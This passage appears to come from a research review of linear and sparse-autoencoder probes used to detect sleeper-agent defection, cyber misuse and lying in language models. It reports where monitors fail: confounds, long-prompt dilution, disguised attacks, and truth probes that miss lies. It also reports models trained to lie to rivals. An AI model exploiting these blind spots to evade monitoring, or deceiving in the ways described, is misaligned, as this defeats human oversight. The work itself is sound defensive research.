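They built the detector from a contrast pair, two texts that differ in one respect. Here the texts were the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and the same question followed by "yes". They subtracted the model's activation on the "yes" text from its activation on the "no" text to get a direction *d*, and scored each new prompt by *d* · *h*. This pair, which mentioned neither the year nor any code, gave an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. Several similar questions, including one about doing something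 dangerous, also gave more than 99 per cent.

The method found nothing in a version of the model without the sleeper-agent training, as it should. But the wording of the question mattered less than one might expect. Questions that merely had an obvious true answer produced scores as high as 98.7 per cent. Most random directions scored poorly, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 per cent.

Many directions could separate coding prompts with one year from those with the other, because the two groups' activations lay far apart in the model's middle layers. Prompts on other subjects did not separate by year in this way, which suggests that the activations reflected the coming misbehaviour and not just the year.

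The probes were excellent detectors for these models, but their accuracy is weak evidence that they measure anything like unhelpfulness or danger. MacDiarmid and colleagues also warn that the wide separation may be a by-product of how the sleeper agents were made. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might show no such separation.

Barez and colleagues use this case to explain why a probe can work without any causal claim. They say the purpose of such a filter is to detect "encoded deceptive intent". The experiment tested the narrower question of which prompts would make a particular model misbehave.

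### Sparse autoencoders as classifiers

If SAE features match concepts better than raw activations do, a classifier built on them should need fewer training examples and rely less on confounds. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 classification tasks and mainly the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected up to 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them.

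They compared this with five methods that used raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For most comparisons, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result on test data. This prevents a method from looking good because someone chose it after seeing the test results.

| Difficulty | What they changed | Effect of using SAEs |
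|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 per cent of examples in one class | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Changed inputs | Test prompts translated or otherwise altered | Often worse than logistic regression |

With plentiful, balanced data, a practitioner would have chosen SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them to the available methods slightly lowered average performance. An earlier positive result may have depended on weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues combined SAE features from every token but gave the baseline only the last token, SAE probes did better on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets. This fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines also had a good way to combine tokens.

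The question isn't fully settled. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that SAE-based methods did better than probes on raw activations when little computation was available at run time.

One of the 113 tasks shows that a classifier can be accurate because of a confound. The task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, and a single SAE feature did so with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Logistic regression on the raw activations also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the SAE had not introduced the problem. A detector that relied on this difference could fail if someone removed the last character of a text.

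Another feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99. After Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The label did not indicate that the feature would miss the phrase in French.

### Probes that watch models in use

Probes have improved quickly as monitors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later linear probe was almost as hard to get past as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were also more independent than those of two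 separate classifiers, so combining a probe with a classifier helped.

Google DeepMind has used probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table also includes harmful requests that a language model had disguised as stories. The weighted error combines nine tests and penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily.

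| Detector | Long attacks missed (%) | Disguised attacks missed (%) | False alarms on long harmless prompts (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.13 | 47.56 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 43.39 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe with short windows | 3.03 | 42.46 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.06 | 20.65 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

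The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averaged over all the tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999. The best probes instead averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average. The linear probe's average score was associated with harm in short prompts, but that association depended on the prompts' length.

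Running the windowed probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the text. Sending only the probe's uncertain cases, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though these estimates had wide uncertainty. None of the methods handled disguised attacks well.

A more recent monitor is closer to working alone. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. It has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so it is not a linear probe. They trained it on more than a million passages that a language model had labelled harmful or harmless. On four chips, the probe reduced the model's output in tokens per second by at most 8 per cent, and adding a fifth chip cut the loss to 0.6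 per cent with 64 simultaneous users.

The probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages when the threshold was set to raise an alarm on at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations. Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7 per cent. But the probe also raised false alarms on 10.8 per cent of harmless passages, against 7.2 per cent for Kimi K3, and the two were close at detecting harmful conversations as a whole (94.1 and 92.6 per cent). The probe had also been trained for this task, while Kimi K3 worked from general instructions.

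Performance again depended on the kind of case. At a stricter setting, the probe detected 92.1 per cent of harmful conversations in synthetic data but 72.7 per cent in data from real deployments. On isolated requests, three language models reading the text did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. When Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards, the probe reduced the share that succeeded undetected from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But the attacker had no feedback from the probe, so this doesn't show how well the probe would resist someone trying to evade it.

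Their experiment with labels also illustrates the confounding objection. They trained one version on labels for individual passages and another on a single label for each conversation. On a score where 0.5 is chance, the version trained on conversation labels was slightly better at recognising harmful conversations (0.958 against 0.947) but much worse at picking out the harmful requests within them (0.641 against 0.900). It had learned signs that a conversation contained harm somewhere, but those signs did not reliably show which requests were harmful. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) similarly warns, citing other work, that even an AUC of 0.998 does not necessarily mean that a monitor identifies malicious content.

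### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A confound is hardest to notice when it matches the label on every training example. This can easily happen with truth probes, which researchers hope will catch models that lie. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* tests whether probes trained on simple examples can also detect realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* examines what a truth probe learns when all its training examples are honest.

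In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the correct bit and a rival the wrong one.

| User | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on them to predict the truth gets the same data and labels as one trained to predict the expected answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". The model gives its answer as a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so the probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

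With rivals, the two labels are opposites, and exchanging the labels reverses every comparison that an AUROC counts. For the same probe on the same rival trials,

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards to play the game, lied on every rival trial tested. At its last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and so 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

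For example, suppose the activation is (*t*, 3*a*), where *t* is the truth and *a* is the expected answer, each +1 or −1. On ally trials *a* equals *t*, so the weights (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.3) both give *t*, and the usual penalty on large weights favours the second pair. On rival trials *a* equals −*t*, so the second pair gives 0.1*t* − 0.9*t* = −0.8*t*, which is always the wrong answer. Training on both kinds of trial rules out the second pair.

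The labels alone do not determine which property a probe will follow. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same rival trials, one trained on that version of the prompt and one carried over from another. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, so testing on more honest examples would not have distinguished them, but their AUROCs for the truth with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

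This is a serious problem for a lie detector that raises an alarm whenever the probe's reading of the truth differs from the model's answer. A probe that follows the expected answer will tend to match the model's lies, and the detector will then miss them.

Mixed training restores the truth reading, but it needs labelled examples of lying, which may not exist before anyone has caught the model lying. It also used about twice as many examples, so part of the improvement could come from the extra data. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma and reached perfect accuracy in later layers. This result makes copying less likely, but none of the models tested on that variant lied reliably.

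Perfect decoding still doesn't show that the model uses the bit. Jayabahu tried much larger doses in addition to the weak steering described earlier. In the reward-trained Gemma, adding the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even at 1.35 times the typical length of an activation. In Qwen2.5-14B, a dose of 2.18 times that length made 56.9 per cent of answers truthful on rival trials where the bit was 1.

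The Qwen result could come from a general push towards answering "1", which is the truthful answer on exactly those trials. Every trial received the same dose, so the test can't separate such a push from a change in the model's representation of the bit. If a positive dose stands for a bit of 1, a model that lies by reading the bit and reversing it should, if anything, answer "0" more often. The failure in Gemma doesn't prove that the bit is unused either, since a direction may decode the bit accurately but work poorly for steering.

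### Whether prediction is enough

Supporters of pragmatic interpretability argue that researchers should judge methods by measurable results. Joshi and colleagues attribute this position to Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), who recommend choosing test tasks where success would be progress toward a larger goal. By this standard, a probe that catches more attacks at the same false-alarm rate is better, even if no one knows what information it relies on.

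Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other conditions only if the test rules out explanations that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. Causal assumptions specify which quantities can vary independently and what data would tell them apart, so researchers can predict when a result will transfer instead of finding out after it fails. Joshi and colleagues accept that predictive success may be enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical uses.

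The aliasing game supports their argument. Comparing the two sets of labels shows, before anyone trains a probe, that only the rival trials can distinguish truth from the expected answer. Their other example is less convincing. They say SAE probes failed on altered inputs because the training data didn't settle which features should carry over. But logistic regression probes trained on the same data often did better on those inputs, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

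The disagreement is also narrower for detectors than for other uses. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that classification needs only a representation that keeps the classes linearly separable, while editing a model's knowledge requires isolating individual elements. A detector depends on assumptions about how the property and its confounds vary in the world, not on the claim that the model uses what the probe detects. Kramár and colleagues found and repaired the failure on long prompts by testing for it, without making that claim. But testing can reveal failures only under conditions that someone thought to include.

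Barez and colleagues divide the uses of probes as follows.

| Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Establishing that information is present | Claiming that the model uses it |
| Comparing how strongly layers encode a property | Concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent |
| Checking for sensitive information | Claiming to understand a mechanism from probes alone |
| Suggesting hypotheses for causal tests | Using probe results to support causal hypotheses |
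| Early detection, or sorting cases for further analysis | Evaluating alignment or safety |

The aliasing study confirms the warning about low accuracy, since one probe had an AUROC of 0.006 even though another recovered the truth perfectly. It also shows that the claim "information is present" needs care, because the ally trials supported "the truth is encoded" and "the expected answer is encoded" equally well. Only cases where the two differ could justify choosing between them.

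Probe-based detection now seems useful as more than a first step. In the Gemini system, the probe classified about 92 per cent of cases without passing them on, and Alfano and colleagues tested their probe as a standalone monitor. The results support such uses under conditions like those tested, but they don't justify judging a whole model safe because its probe flags nothing. The sleeper-agent direction may not exist in a model that became deceptive in another way, and a truth probe trained only on honest answers could miss every lie.
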